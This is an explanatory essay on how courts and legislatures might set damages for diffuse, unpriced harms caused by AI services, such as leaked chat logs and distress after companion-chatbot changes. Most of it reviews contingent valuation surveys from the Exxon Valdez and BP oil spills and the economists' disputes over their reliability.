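# How to quantify damages for diffuse, non-market harms caused by AI systems

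## The harms in question and what damages are for

Damages are money that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay for harm. If a delivery van breaks a shop window, the amount is easy to find because a glazier can quote a price for the repair. Some of the losses that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause have no market price. They are spread across millions of people, each of whom loses a little, such as the privacy of a conversation or confidence that a news video shows a real event. A court or legislature that wants AI companies to answer for these losses must still put an amount on them, and lawyers and economists disagree about how to do that.

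A *diffuse harm* is a loss spread over so many people that each person's share is small or hard to prove. A *non-market harm* is the loss of something that has no price because nobody buys or sells it. Harms are often both, but they can be only one. For example, a cartel that adds a cent to the price of every loaf of bread causes a diffuse harm that can be priced exactly. A parent's grief for a child is a non-market harm that falls on very few people.

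### Three cases

The app Chat & Ask AI passes users' questions to chatbots from larger companies, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A faulty setting left its users' stored messages open to outsiders, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. The security researcher who found the gap could access 300 million messages, some about suicide, from more than 25 million users. Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, reported a similar failure at another AI service. Private messages can also reach outsiders without an accident. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, audited the web versions of 42 chat platforms and found that 21 pass conversation titles to outside tracking companies and nine pass on users' exact words.

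When private messages leak, a few victims may face blackmail or lose a job, and they can prove their losses. Most victims will never learn whether a stranger read their messages, so the harm is diffuse. It is non-market because nobody sells the secrecy of a past conversation.

The second case is distress among people who use companion chatbots, programs that act as a friend or partner over months or years. It often follows a company's decision to close the service, remove a feature or swap the underlying model. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 such changes and, for 19 of them, compares posts in the products' Reddit forums before and after. For an average change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1 percent, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5 percent. These figures need some caution because software classified the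 posts and no clinician examined anyone, the 95 percent interval for suicidal expression includes no change, and the list leans toward changes that had already drawn complaints. Even a perfect version of the study would show only a shift in how a community talks. The harm is diffuse because the study could not identify which users would have been fine without the change.

Users in this case pay a subscription fee, but the fee is the price of access and gives little indication of what the attachment is worth to them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a survey in which users of Replika, a companion app, expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology they were asked about. They expected to mourn only the loss of a pet more.

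In the third case it may be impossible to name a single victim. AI systems make it easy to produce text and video, some of it false. People who see enough false content may start to doubt true reports as well, and honest publishers then have to work harder to be believed. This harms the *information ecosystem*, meaning the sources, channels and habits through which a public learns what is true. In *Data Pollution*, the legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar (2018) described a similar harm from political groups' use of Facebook's personal data, which may have distorted votes. Ben-Shahar argued that the main harm was to the election and to everyone who lives with its result, and that the injury to the users whose data the groups took was a poor measure of it. Fake videos can likewise harm people who never see them, by influencing other voters.

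Some of these cases are harder than others. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sorts AI risks by their complexity and by how long a response takes. Insurers cope well when they can identify the victims and estimate the loss, but badly with slow, diffuse damage such as environmental decline. The leak is closer to the manageable end of this range because the company at least has a list of its users, while the decline in trustworthy news is at the difficult end.

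### Two aims that can call for different sums

Damages are meant to *compensate* victims for what they lost and to *deter* other firms facing the same choice by making carelessness more expensive than care. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, a set of chapters written for a book due in 2003, examines how liability changes the incentive to reduce risk before turning to how it compensates victims.

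To see how damages deter harm, suppose a chatbot company can prevent $10 million of harm by spending $2 million on security. Society would be $8 million better off, but a company that considers only its own finances will spend the money only if it otherwise expects to pay more than $2 million in damages. Its expected payment is the award multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the award is the full $10 million and the chance of losing in court is one in five, the expected payment is $2 million, and the company has no financial reason to prefer either course.

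If the same harm is spread across a million people at $10 each, none of them sues, because the time and fees a claim requires would far outweigh the $10. The company expects to pay nothing and keeps its $2 million, while the public loses $10 million. A class action, in which one lawsuit covers everyone with the same claim, can make some of these cases worth bringing, but the court must still work out the amount of damages.

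Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied this reasoning to AI companies before chatbots were a mass product. They expected firms to spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders, because those harms do not add to the firms' own costs. They also noted that staff and managers care about more than profit, and treated the purely profit-seeking firm as a worst case.

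The first difference between compensation and deterrence is that compensation must reach the victims, whereas deterrence only requires the firm to pay. Ben-Shahar notes that if deterrence were the only goal, a court could ignore the problem of dividing the money. US courts have sometimes done something similar by sending the part of a class settlement that they could not distribute to organizations that work in the victims' interest, though judges have questioned whether courts have the power to do this. Not dividing the money saves administrative expense, which Shavell counts as a separate consideration and which can outweigh the others when individual losses are small. If verifying and paying each $10 claim costs $3, processing a million claims costs $3 million.

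They also differ on how much to award. *Pain and Suffering*, an article on damages for personal injury, distinguishes between giving injurers the right incentives, making victims whole, and providing the insurance that victims would have chosen for themselves. For a stolen laptop worth $1,000, each purpose calls for an award of $1,000. For a user who grieves over a deleted companion, the amounts probably differ. The right incentive depends on what users would have paid to avoid the risk. Making her whole takes enough money to restore her earlier well-being, and for some losses no sum may do that. She might have bought no insurance, because grief does not make an extra dollar more useful to her. People who disagree about the size of an award for distress therefore often disagree about its purpose.

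Of the 30 changes to companion chatbots that Do and colleagues collected, 15 were made for safety or regulatory reasons, including Character.AI's decision to bar users under 18 from open-ended chat. A teenager distressed by that decision has suffered a real loss, and a compensation scheme might well count it. But if companies must pay for the distress and get no credit for the harm they prevented, other companies will hesitate to protect minors.

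### What goes into an amount

A court can award several kinds of damages for one wrong. *Compensatory damages* are meant to put victims where they would have been without the harm. If a leak exposes a user to blackmail and she pays a lawyer $300 for help, compensatory damages return the $300. They also include *general damages*, which cover non-financial losses, such as her fear while the threat lasted. *Statutory damages* are an amount or range that a law fixes for each violation or victim, and she can collect them without proving the size of her loss. *Punitive damages* are added to compensation to punish the company and deter others.

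Economists value a loss that has no market price by looking at the trade-offs people would make. *Willingness to pay* is the most a person would give up to gain something or prevent its loss. *Willingness to accept* is the least she would take to give it up. The US oil spill rules in *Natural Resource Damage Assessments* (2012), from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), allow either as a definition of value. The two amounts can differ widely. A user who can spare only $5 a month to keep her chats private might refuse $500 to have them published. Which amount is fair depends partly on who held the right in the first place. If she had the right to keep her chats private, willingness to accept seems the better fit, since she should not have to pay for what was already hers.

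*Use value* comes from direct use, such as swimming at a beach or reading a newspaper. *Nonuse value*, also called passive use or existence value, is what people would pay to protect something they never use. Someone in Ohio may care about an Alaskan shoreline she will never visit, and someone who follows no news may still want her neighbors to vote on accurate information. If nonuse value counts toward damages, the people with a loss can include the whole population instead of only users, and even a few dollars each adds up to a very large sum.

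Every measure of loss also needs a *baseline*, the condition that would have existed without the harmful act. This may differ from the condition just before the act. If a fishery was already shrinking by 5 percent a year, a spill caused only the decline beyond that. The *interim loss* is what the public loses between the harm and full recovery.

### The oil-spill precedent

Oil spills raised most of these problems decades before chatbots did, and the United States created a procedure to handle them. In a *natural resource damage assessment*, public officials put a dollar amount on harm to public natural resources and claim it from whoever is responsible. The Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 set off a dispute over how to value such harm. Governments used the procedure after the BP spill of 2010, which released an estimated 4.1 million barrels of oil, according to the Congressional Research Service's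 *The 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*.

The claimants are *trustees*, officials of the federal government, states, tribes or foreign governments who act for the public. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (33 U.S.C. § 2706), they can recover the cost of restoring or replacing the damaged resource, its lost value until it recovers, and the reasonable cost of the assessment. Suppose a spill closes a beach for two summers. If cleaning and replanting cost $3 million, the public misses 100,000 visits worth $20 each, and the studies cost $200,000, the claim is $5.2 million. *Natural Resource Damages Under CERCLA and OPA* explains that federal law requires trustees to spend the money only on restoring, replacing or acquiring the equivalent of what the spill injured, so individual beachgoers receive none of it.

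Harm from a spill closely resembles harm from AI because the loss is public and much of it has no price. In *Valuing natural assets*, a collection that grew out of a 1988 conference, Kopp and Smith measure the damage by the fall in the value people place on such unpriced services, and this measure isn't specific to beaches. A spill can also usually be traced to one ship or well with an owner who can pay. The trustee sues once on behalf of everyone, which solves the problem of the million people with $10 claims.

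The analogy fails in several places, most seriously for news. Trustees can sue because the public already has a legal interest in the coast. Governments hold lands, waters and living resources in trust for the people under a doctrine that NOAA's *Trustee Role* traces to Roman law. Nobody holds the information ecosystem in trust. Ben-Shahar thinks any scheme of compensation for data pollution would have to rely on public enforcement. A legislature could appoint a trustee for the information ecosystem, but there would be no similar legal tradition behind the role.

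Baselines are also harder to estimate. NOAA lets trustees use historical records or comparable places that the oil did not reach. For trust in news, there may be no comparable place, because the same AI systems are in use almost everywhere, and historical records also reflect the effects of politics, social media and newspapers' finances. Tracing a share of the damage to one firm is a separate problem, because many developers, users and platforms contribute to what people read.

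The First Amendment may limit claims over AI output in a way that it does not limit claims over oil spills. It protects a great deal of expression in the United States, including much that is false, but lawyers dispute how far that protection covers a machine's output. An official who sued over less reliable news would also have to say which statements had made it less reliable, and many people who would trust the government to count the seabirds killed by a spill would not trust it to make that judgment.

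Most of these objections don't apply to the leaked conversations. That case involves one company, a known date and a fairly clear baseline, and a lawsuit over a careless security setting wouldn't threaten anyone's speech. The distressed companion users are an intermediate case. The company is identifiable, but the baseline is less clear because some users were lonely or unwell before they downloaded the product. A method that works for one of these harms may therefore be useless for another.

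There are five main approaches to setting damages. The first is to survey the public about what it would pay to prevent the loss, a technique called *contingent valuation*, and add up the answers. The second is to charge the firm the cost of repairing the damage, rather than valuing the loss. The third is for a legislature to fix a sum for each violation or victim, so that nobody has to prove the size of a loss. The fourth is for courts to assess each victim's distress on the evidence, as plaintiffs in the current chatbot lawsuits ask them to. The fifth is to charge firms for the harm their conduct was likely to cause, whether or not anyone can measure the harm that resulted.

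## Measuring the public's loss with surveys

In a contingent valuation survey, interviewers ask a sample of households whether they would pay a specific amount for a specific plan to prevent a loss. The method is called "contingent" because the answers depend on the plan described. Most of these surveys are done to help governments weigh the costs and benefits of a policy rather than for lawsuits. In *Contingent Valuation*, Carson (2012) counts thousands of them in more than 130 countries, on subjects from river pollution to a new baseball stadium. Richard Carson, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, helped lead the surveys on both the Exxon Valdez and BP spills. Much of the case for the method comes from people like him who conduct the surveys, often for governments.

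### The case for asking the public

Suppose a spill kills 100,000 seabirds on a coast that few people visit. Trustees can add up the losses from canceled fishing trips and boat tours, but the total may be small. Many people who have never been there would have paid something to save the birds, but no market records this. Carson argues that leaving out such a loss means valuing it at zero, which is "never likely to be the right choice."

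Economists usually prefer to infer values from what people do. If visitors spend $40 on gas to reach a beach, the trip must be worth at least $40 to them, and house prices can show what buyers will pay for cleaner air. But people can care about a distant shoreline without buying anything or traveling anywhere, so their behavior doesn't reveal its nonuse value. Carson and Hanemann (2005), in *Contingent Valuation*, therefore describe surveys as the only approach that can generally capture this part of a loss.

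An article in Choices (1993) argues that a court would have good grounds to ignore lost nonuse value only if surveys measured it very badly. Economic theory supports counting this value in principle, because people can be worse off when they lose something they care about, whether or not they use it. The only reason to exclude it is the practical difficulty of measuring it.

These arguments are persuasive against ignoring nonuse value, but they do not show that a survey's estimate is closer to the truth than zero. If the public's real loss is $100 million and a survey estimates it at $3 billion, ignoring the loss would be the smaller mistake. A court could also use neither figure and charge for repair instead. The case for surveys therefore depends on how well they work, and their defenders have put great effort into designing them.

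### How a survey works

The Exxon Valdez study shows the procedure in detail. The tanker hit a reef on March 24, 1989, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska. As the state prepared to sue Exxon, it paid for a survey to estimate the lost nonuse value. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues spent 18 months on the questionnaire, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys (*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, 2003).

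Respondents need to know what the injury was. Interviewers spent almost half of the 40-minute interview explaining the spill, a plan to prevent another one and how households would pay for it. They said that searchers had found 22,600 dead birds, that the spill had killed an estimated 75,000 to 150,000, and that no Alaskan bird species faced extinction. They also said that scientists expected the bird populations to recover within three to five years. A respondent who imagined an extinction would have valued a worse spill than the one that happened. When the researchers could not decide between two designs, they chose the one more likely to lower the estimate, so they showed no photographs of oiled birds.

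Before surveying people about a loss, researchers need to describe what the public has lost. This is easier for an oil spill, where scientists can count the dead birds, than for some AI harms, such as a decline in trustworthy news.

The plan concerns a future spill, although the lawsuit is about a past one. Willingness to accept, the payment people would require to agree to a spill, would fit the lawsuit better, but respondents find such an offer implausible. The researchers therefore asked what people would pay to prevent another spill like the past one, which should give a lower figure. Under the plan, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound and keep any spill from spreading. The escorts would run for ten years, by which time all tankers had to have double hulls.

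If the plan went ahead, households would pay an unavoidable one-time federal tax, and the oil companies would pay a one-time tax too. A single payment strains a family's budget more than installments, so it tends to lower the estimate.

Respondents then voted for or against the plan at a stated cost. Just before the vote, interviewers read out reasons that other people had given for voting no, such as having more important uses for the money. Older surveys often asked people to name the most they would pay, and many respondents didn't answer. Other surveys raised the amount step by step until the respondent refused, but the final amount depended on the starting one, according to Carson and Czajkowski in *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*.

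A yes vote at $60 shows only that the plan is worth at least $60 to that household, so the researchers randomly assigned each household one of four costs: $10, $30, $60 or $120. Random assignment should have made the four groups alike in other ways, so the drop in yes votes from one cost to the next shows roughly how many households value the plan at an amount between the two.

Follow-up questions helped the researchers interpret the votes. Interviewers named a higher cost after a yes and a lower one after a no, asked for reasons, and checked whether respondents had believed the description. They also let lukewarm supporters change their vote. About 18 percent of respondents volunteered that Exxon or the oil companies should pay for the whole plan, and they were willing to pay much less than otherwise similar respondents. Their votes probably reflected a view about who was to blame more than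 indifference to the Sound. Researchers surveying the public about a chatbot company's leak could expect the same reaction.

### Why a yes-or-no vote should reward honest answers

Survey respondents don't have to pay what they say they would pay. In 1954, the economist Paul Samuelson predicted that people would understate their interest in a public good so that others would bear the cost. Critics of contingent valuation expect the opposite, since overstating costs respondents nothing. Carson and Theodore Groves published an answer to both in 2007. *Incentive and information properties of preference questions* (Carson and Groves 2011) restates their argument that the right kind of question gives people no reason to lie in either direction.

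The question must be *consequential*, meaning the respondent believes her answer may influence a decision and cares about the outcome. If she thinks her answer won't affect the decision, every answer serves her equally well, and economic theory cannot predict which she will give.

Suppose she does think it matters, and the escort ships are worth $100 to her. At a tax of $60, a yes vote improves her chance of getting something worth $100 for $60. At a tax of $120, a yes vote makes her more likely to pay more than the ships are worth to her, so she should vote no. A dishonest vote can only move the decision away from what she wants, however other people vote.

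For Carson and Groves's result to hold, the government must be able to collect the tax from everyone, including people who voted no. The vote must be a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that doesn't affect any other offer, and a higher share of yes votes must never make the plan less likely to go ahead. The vote does not have to bind the government, and a random sample can stand in for the whole electorate.

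Other kinds of question create worse incentives. If a charity asks whether people would donate $50 to save a wetland, someone who wants it saved can say yes to encourage the campaign, then leave the giving to others. If an interviewer asks for the most she would pay, she can exaggerate without losing anything. Even the Exxon Valdez survey weakened the incentive to answer truthfully by asking about a second amount. A respondent who has accepted $60 and then hears $120 may suspect that the government would waste the extra money, and refuse even though the ships are worth $150 to her. In practice this mattered little, since using only the first vote lowered the researchers' most cautious average by less than $2.

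These conditions limit which AI harms suit the method. A government cannot compel people to buy a private good, so asking whether they would pay more for a secure chatbot would not guarantee honest answers. A vote on a tax-funded agency to inspect every chatbot company's security could meet the conditions. But it would measure how much the public values inspections, which may differ greatly from what past users lost when their conversations leaked.

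Some evidence suggests that well-designed surveys do not overstate value. Carson cites a review of 83 studies that compared survey estimates with estimates from behavior, such as travel to a fishing lake. On average, the survey estimate was 89 percent of the behavioral one. The review covers only goods whose value can be estimated from behavior, so it cannot test estimates of nonuse value. Comparisons with real ballot measures are more relevant because those votes often involve both use and nonuse value. The survey results were close to the actual votes, but few such comparisons exist.

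Carson and Groves's argument also works best for respondents who can tell what the plan is worth to them. An incentive to be honest helps little when a respondent has never thought about Alaskan seabirds and has 40 minutes to form an opinion. The incentive is also weak, because one answer among a thousand barely changes the outcome. Voters in elections face both problems and governments still act on the results, but elections do not usually determine how much a company owes.

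### The Exxon Valdez estimate and the settlement

Interviewers reached 75 percent of the eligible households in a national sample. Support for the escort ships fell from 67 percent at a price of $10 to 34 percent at $120. Two years later, another organization repeated the survey nationwide and got almost identical estimates. The similarity is good evidence that the answers were not due to chance, though a biased questionnaire would also give similar answers twice.

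The median household was willing to pay about $30. The researchers multiplied the median by the number of English-speaking households and reported a loss of $2.8 billion. They called this conservative because a median can understate the total. If three neighbors would pay $0, $30 and $300, three times the median is $90, but together they would pay $330. The average is the right statistic for calculating a total loss. Carson and colleagues later calculated that a cautious average of $53.60 would have given $4.87 billion, and an average taken from a fitted curve $7.19 billion. The same survey answers can therefore produce damages that differ by a factor of about 2.6, depending on the statistic used.

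Even the lowest of these totals is far larger than the loss economists could infer from people's behavior. Carson compares his team's figure, which he rounds to $3 billion, with another team's estimate of $4 million for lost recreation in the Sound. If both are right, almost the entire loss was nonuse value, and a court that counted only lost recreation would have charged Exxon for just over 0.1% of the harm.

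According to Carson, Exxon saw the survey's results and then settled for about $3 billion. That total matches the survey's estimate less closely than it appears to, because Exxon paid only $1 billion for damage to natural resources. The other $2 billion was its own spending on response and restoration. Money spent on the response did not count toward damages. A trial would have had to decide how much of the $2 billion that was, whether shipping law capped Exxon's liability, and whether the survey was admissible as proof of the public's loss. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on these questions, and the payment is weak evidence that the estimate was accurate.

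The prevention plan in the survey turned out to be realistic. The Coast Guard later adopted a program much like it, and an escort vessel has since pushed a disabled tanker away from the rocks.

### The NOAA panel

After the settlement, Exxon held a conference to present research it had sponsored. The overall conclusion was that contingent valuation was unreliable. NOAA had to write the damage rules for the new Oil Pollution Act, so it asked five economists and a survey researcher to judge the method. Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow led the panel.

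*Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) concluded that such surveys can produce estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process." The panel expected trustees and defendants to argue over the estimate, and judges and juries to weigh it with other evidence, as they do in other damage cases, rather than treat it as fixing the award within narrow limits.

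The panel accepted part of the critics' case. It agreed that people overstate what they would pay when the purchase is hypothetical, and it knew of no automatic way to correct for this. It recommended cautious design choices that might offset the exaggeration. These should reduce the risk of an excessive award, but nobody can confirm that the caution exactly offsets the exaggeration, because there is no behavior to check a nonuse value against.

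Their main guidelines were to:

- interview a random sample, preferably face to face, and keep the number of refusals low;
- ask about willingness to pay, in the form of a vote, and let people decline to vote;
- describe the plan accurately and test how any photographs affect the answers;
- remind people, before they vote, of similar places that the accident did not damage and of other uses for their money;
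- ask people why they voted as they did;
- wait long enough after the accident for people to believe that nature will recover.

Arrow and colleagues put the burden of proof on the survey's designers. They would judge a survey unreliable if too many people refused to take part, misunderstood the task, did not believe the account of nature's recovery, or could not explain their votes by the plan's cost or value. The estimate also had to respond adequately to the size of the injury, a requirement known as a *scope test*. The Exxon Valdez study had followed most of these recommendations before the panel made them, but it had not asked separate groups about injuries of different sizes. *Contemporary guidance for stated preference studies* later provided a fuller set of recommendations, which also covers surveys about human health.

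Surveys of this quality are expensive, and the panel expected trustees to use them only after major spills. To reduce the cost, it urged the government to value a few reference spills thoroughly. Respondents to later surveys could then say whether they would pay more or less to prevent a new spill than a reference spill. Market researchers had found that surveys measure relative demand better than absolute demand. The proposal might suit data leaks, which happen often and resemble one another. A regulator could value a few typical leaks carefully and place each new one between them.

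### The BP survey

The BP spill of 2010 led to a much larger study. A team that included Carson, Michael Hanemann and Richard Bishop worked for the trustees under NOAA's guidance. In *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion* (Kiderra, 2017), Carson calls it the biggest research project ever done in environmental economics. The design alone took more than three years.

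Between October 2013 and July 2014, nearly 150 interviewers questioned 3,656 adults in their homes. The response rate was 48 percent, well below the Exxon Valdez survey's 75 percent. People who agree to a long interview may differ from people who refuse, so the team mailed a questionnaire to households it had not interviewed and used the 1,492 replies to check for large differences. This check is useful but incomplete, because the mailed questionnaire's response rate was only 51 percent.

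Respondents heard that another spill would happen within 15 years and that a prevention program would completely avert a specified set of injuries. Under the program, oil companies would drill a relief well at the same time as each main well. In 2010, BP had to start a relief well from scratch, and the oil flowed for three months. With a second well already in place, engineers could stop a blowout in days. To convince respondents that their votes could affect the decision, the team sent each household a letter on US Department of Commerce letterhead about the study's importance for policy. Interviewers explained that the government had not yet decided on the program and would need new taxes to pay for it.

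Each person voted once, on a one-time household tax of $15, $65, $135, $265 or $435, assigned at random. The team also assigned each person one of two descriptions of the damage. The shorter one covered oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The longer one added injuries to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

The votes were consistent in two basic ways. Support fell with each increase in the tax, and at every tax level more people voted to prevent the larger set of injuries. Estimated average willingness to pay was at least $136 per household for the smaller set and $153 for the larger. Some earlier surveys found no such difference, though critics also ask how big the difference should be. Multiplying $153 by the 112.6 million households the sample represented gives $17.2 billion.

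BP settled with the governments in April 2016 for $20.8 billion, including $8.8 billion for natural resources, about half the survey's figure. Carson told Kiderra that the estimates were available before the settlement, but the reasoning behind the settlement is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the survey raised the amount. The trustees also had evidence of lost recreation, which NOAA's *Impacts of Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill on Lost Recreational Use* valued at $661 million. NOAA's *Deepwater Horizon Lost Recreational Use Assessment Findings* describes the work of the agency's assessment team as critical to the settlement. The $8.8 billion is far more than the lost recreation, but the difference could reflect the cost of restoring the Gulf as easily as the public's nonuse value.

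### Where the $153 comes from

Anyone can roughly reproduce the BP estimate from the published vote shares. For the larger set of injuries, 57.7 percent voted yes at $15, 48.8 percent at $65, 38.0 percent at $135, 34.6 percent at $265 and 28.1 percent at $435. The drop from 57.7 to 48.8 percent implies that 8.9 percent of households would pay at least $15 but less than $65. A cautious estimate counts each of those households at $15, the lowest amount consistent with the votes. Repeating this for each range gives the following calculation.

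| Most the household would pay | Share of households | Counted as | Adds to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $15 | 42.3% | $0 | $0.00 |
| $15 to $65 | 8.9% | $15 | $1.34 |
| $65 to $135 | 10.8% | $65 | $7.02 |
| $135 to $265 | 3.4% | $135 | $4.59 |
| $265 to $435 | 6.5% | $265 | $17.23 |
| $435 or more | 28.1% | $435 | $122.24 |

The total is about $152, close to the published $153. For the smaller set of injuries, the same method gives about $132 rather than the published $136, perhaps because of how the team weighted its sample.

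People who voted yes at $435 account for about $122 of the $152, or 80 percent. Only 360 people were asked about that tax with the larger set of injuries, and about 100 of them voted yes. Their votes contribute almost $14 billion of the $17.2 billion. The margin of error on the $153 is only about $13 either way, so the sample size isn't in itself a problem, but the estimate depends heavily on those people meaning what they said.

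The average also depends on the highest tax the researchers tested. If that had been $265, the same votes would have given an average of about $105. If they had also tested a tax of $1,000 and 15 percent had accepted it, the average would have risen to about $237. Neither change would alter what anyone was willing to pay. A defender of the method can reply that a lower bound should behave this way, because some of the people who accepted $435 would have paid more and the method ignores the excess.

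That reply assumes that the yes votes were sincere. This is plausible, since a one-time tax of $435 is less than 1 percent of a $60,000 income. But support fell only from 38.0 to 28.1 percent as the tax more than tripled from $135 to $435, which could also happen if some people were voting to protect the Gulf without thinking much about the price. If half of those who accepted $435 would actually have paid nothing, the average would drop to about $91 and the national total to about $10.3 billion.

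## The case against survey-based damages

Some economists think most people have no settled value for a distant coastline and make one up when an interviewer asks, which would be a more basic problem than a few insincere votes at high prices. Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?*, concluded that the surveys were unsuitable for assessing damages. In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012), Hausman wrote that respondents are often "essentially inventing their answers on the fly." Until researchers fix these problems, he would give the surveys "zero weight" in public decisions. McFadden and Train (2017), in *Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, collected further studies that question the method's continued use.

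These critics think a survey's number can be worse than no number. A court may treat a figure such as "$17.2 billion" as a measurement, and the parties may bargain around it, even if it mostly reflects how the researchers worded the question. Without an estimate, the court would know it had to set damages another way, such as by the cost of restoration. Defenders accept many of the criticisms but reject the conclusion. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (Haab, Interis and colleagues, 2013) argued that the debate was still open and that dismissing the method was unwarranted.

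Nobody can check a nonuse value against a market price. Diamond and Hausman therefore wanted researchers to test whether people's answers to related questions are consistent.

### Scope

In the best-known test, researchers working for Exxon asked three groups of people what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil with nets so that migrating birds would not die in them. They told one group that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and the third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds saved raised the average by only 10 percent.

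Defenders of these surveys blame such results on poor design. Carson's *Contingent Valuation Surveys* describes how researchers traced them to problems such as respondents confusing the thing they are valuing with something larger or smaller. The bird study may have had this problem. It also described the deaths as much less than 1 percent, less than 1 percent, or about 2 percent of the bird population, and respondents may have taken all three to mean "a few birds."

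Better surveys can detect scope, as the BP survey did, but how large the difference should be is less clear. John Whitehead, an economist at Appalachian State University and a frequent defender of the method, proposed measuring it with *scope elasticity*, roughly the percentage rise in willingness to pay when the benefit grows by 1 percent. In the bird study it is about 0.02. One chapter of McFadden and Train's book suggested 0.2 or 0.5 as possible thresholds for an adequate response. With an elasticity of 0.2, the group asked about saving 200,000 birds would have offered about $200, and with 0.5 about $800. Whitehead correctly objects in his *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods* (2024) that neither threshold has an objective basis, but the bird study's elasticity is far below both.

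A 2012 review by William Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train found that only a little more than a third of scope studies clearly passed. In *They doth protest too much, methinks* (2024), Whitehead disputes that count. One of his own papers counted as a pass, but only after a referee and an editor had him remove analyses in which the result weakened. Another kept such analyses and counted as "mixed." Whitehead is right that the categories are crude, but his example also suggests that the data behind some published passes are weaker than the papers show.

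### Embedding

A related problem is that people may value the same thing very differently alone than as part of a package. *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation* (Bishop, 2018) reports the results of a telephone survey around Vancouver in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch tested this. Respondents who considered only better rescue equipment and personnel offered an average of $123. A second group valued disaster preparedness as a whole at $152, then assigned $75 of that to rescue. A third group offered $136 for a long list of environmental services, including parks, clean air and disaster preparedness, and assigned $14 of that to rescue.

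Some decline is reasonable, because a household that has just committed money to clean air has less left for rescue equipment. But a fall from $123 to $14 is hard to explain this way, especially since the three groups offered similar totals for very different packages. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were paying for moral satisfaction, the *warm glow* of supporting a good cause. If so, the total is a poor measure of the cause's value.

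Bishop, who worked on the BP survey, replies that warm glow is a real benefit to the person who feels it, so economists should count it, and that in theory it would produce embedding only in extreme conditions. He also points to experiments in which people buying ordinary goods with real money show the same inconsistency. Those experiments are a good answer to the charge that surveys are uniquely defective, but they help less in a damages case, where the judge has to choose between $14 and $123. A plaintiff suing over a leak of chatbot messages would want respondents to consider that leak alone, while the company would want them to consider it within a long list of threats to privacy.

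### Adding up

The *adding-up test* requires that the amounts a household would pay for the parts of a benefit, bought one after another, add up to what it would pay for the whole. This is stricter than requiring only that value rise with the size of the benefit. If a household would pay $100 to clean up a river and a lake, and $70 for the river alone, it should be willing to pay $30 for the lake once it has the clean river and has paid for it.

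In *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015) adapted a survey that Oklahoma had used in a lawsuit against poultry companies. Respondents to the original survey voted on a chemical treatment that would restore a polluted river in about 10 years instead of 50, and a lake in about 20 years instead of 60. Desvousges and colleagues divided this improvement into four steps and asked a separate group about each one. People would pay an average of $201 for the whole program, but the amounts for the four steps added up to $610. The researchers concluded that either the survey had not drawn out truthful answers or people's real preferences did not fit standard economic theory.

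*A Comment on "An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations"* (Whitehead, 2017) criticizes both the design and the data. It argues that the researchers never told respondents to imagine having already paid for the earlier steps. People who value each step as if they had spent nothing will naturally offer more in total. *Reply to Whitehead* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2020) replies that respondents did know the earlier steps were in place, and that allowing for the money already spent barely changed the result. Whitehead says he asked for the online questionnaire twice and never received it, which makes this part of the dispute difficult for an outsider to settle.

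Whitehead's complaint about the data is easier to check. Only 172 people voted on the whole program, spread over six prices, and support rose from 61 to 69 percent when the price went up from $45 to $80. He fitted a standard statistical curve to the votes and estimated the whole at $434 and the parts at $1,114. The 95 percent interval for the whole ran from $234 to $2,062, which includes $1,114, so he argues that the data cannot show that the parts differ from the whole. The original Oklahoma survey, with 1,093 people voting on the same program, gave $279 and an interval of only $245 to $328.

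This was Whitehead's second attempt. His first relied on the overlap between two confidence intervals, which does not show that two estimates are statistically indistinguishable. Desvousges and colleagues caught the mistake, and Whitehead called it embarrassing. They also found the same flaws in his own work. In 12 of 15 data sets from his papers, support rose at least once when the price did. Whitehead replied that such flaws are common but were much worse in their data. An economist's blog post, *Shots fired at the end of a debate on contingent valuation* (2025), called the critics' reply a very effective takedown.

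In Whitehead's version, the parts are still worth about 2.6 times the whole. His interval is too wide to prove that the responses fail the adding-up test, but that is far from showing that they pass. The test may also be too strict. Bishop and Boyle (2021), in *On Adding-Up as a Validity Criterion for Stated-Preference Studies*, accept the theory behind it but see practical difficulties, and Whitehead notes that laboratory researchers have struggled to get consistent totals even for market goods.

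But adding-up matters a great deal for damages. If the values from four separate surveys add up to three times the value from one combined survey, a plaintiff could triple an award by describing one accident as four. A court would need a reason from outside the survey to prefer one description.

### Hypothetical bias

*Hypothetical bias* is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. A court could easily correct for a constant gap. If people always stated double what they would pay, for example, the court could halve the estimate.

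The gap between hypothetical and real payments varies. In a chapter of McFadden and Train's book, Foster and Burrows compare 432 pairs of these payments from 77 studies and find that study features such as design explain too little of the variation to support a reliable correction. Whitehead replies that earlier reviews explained two to four times as much of the variation, and that a reasonable person might still find the results useful. He also points to a later review with 908 pairs.

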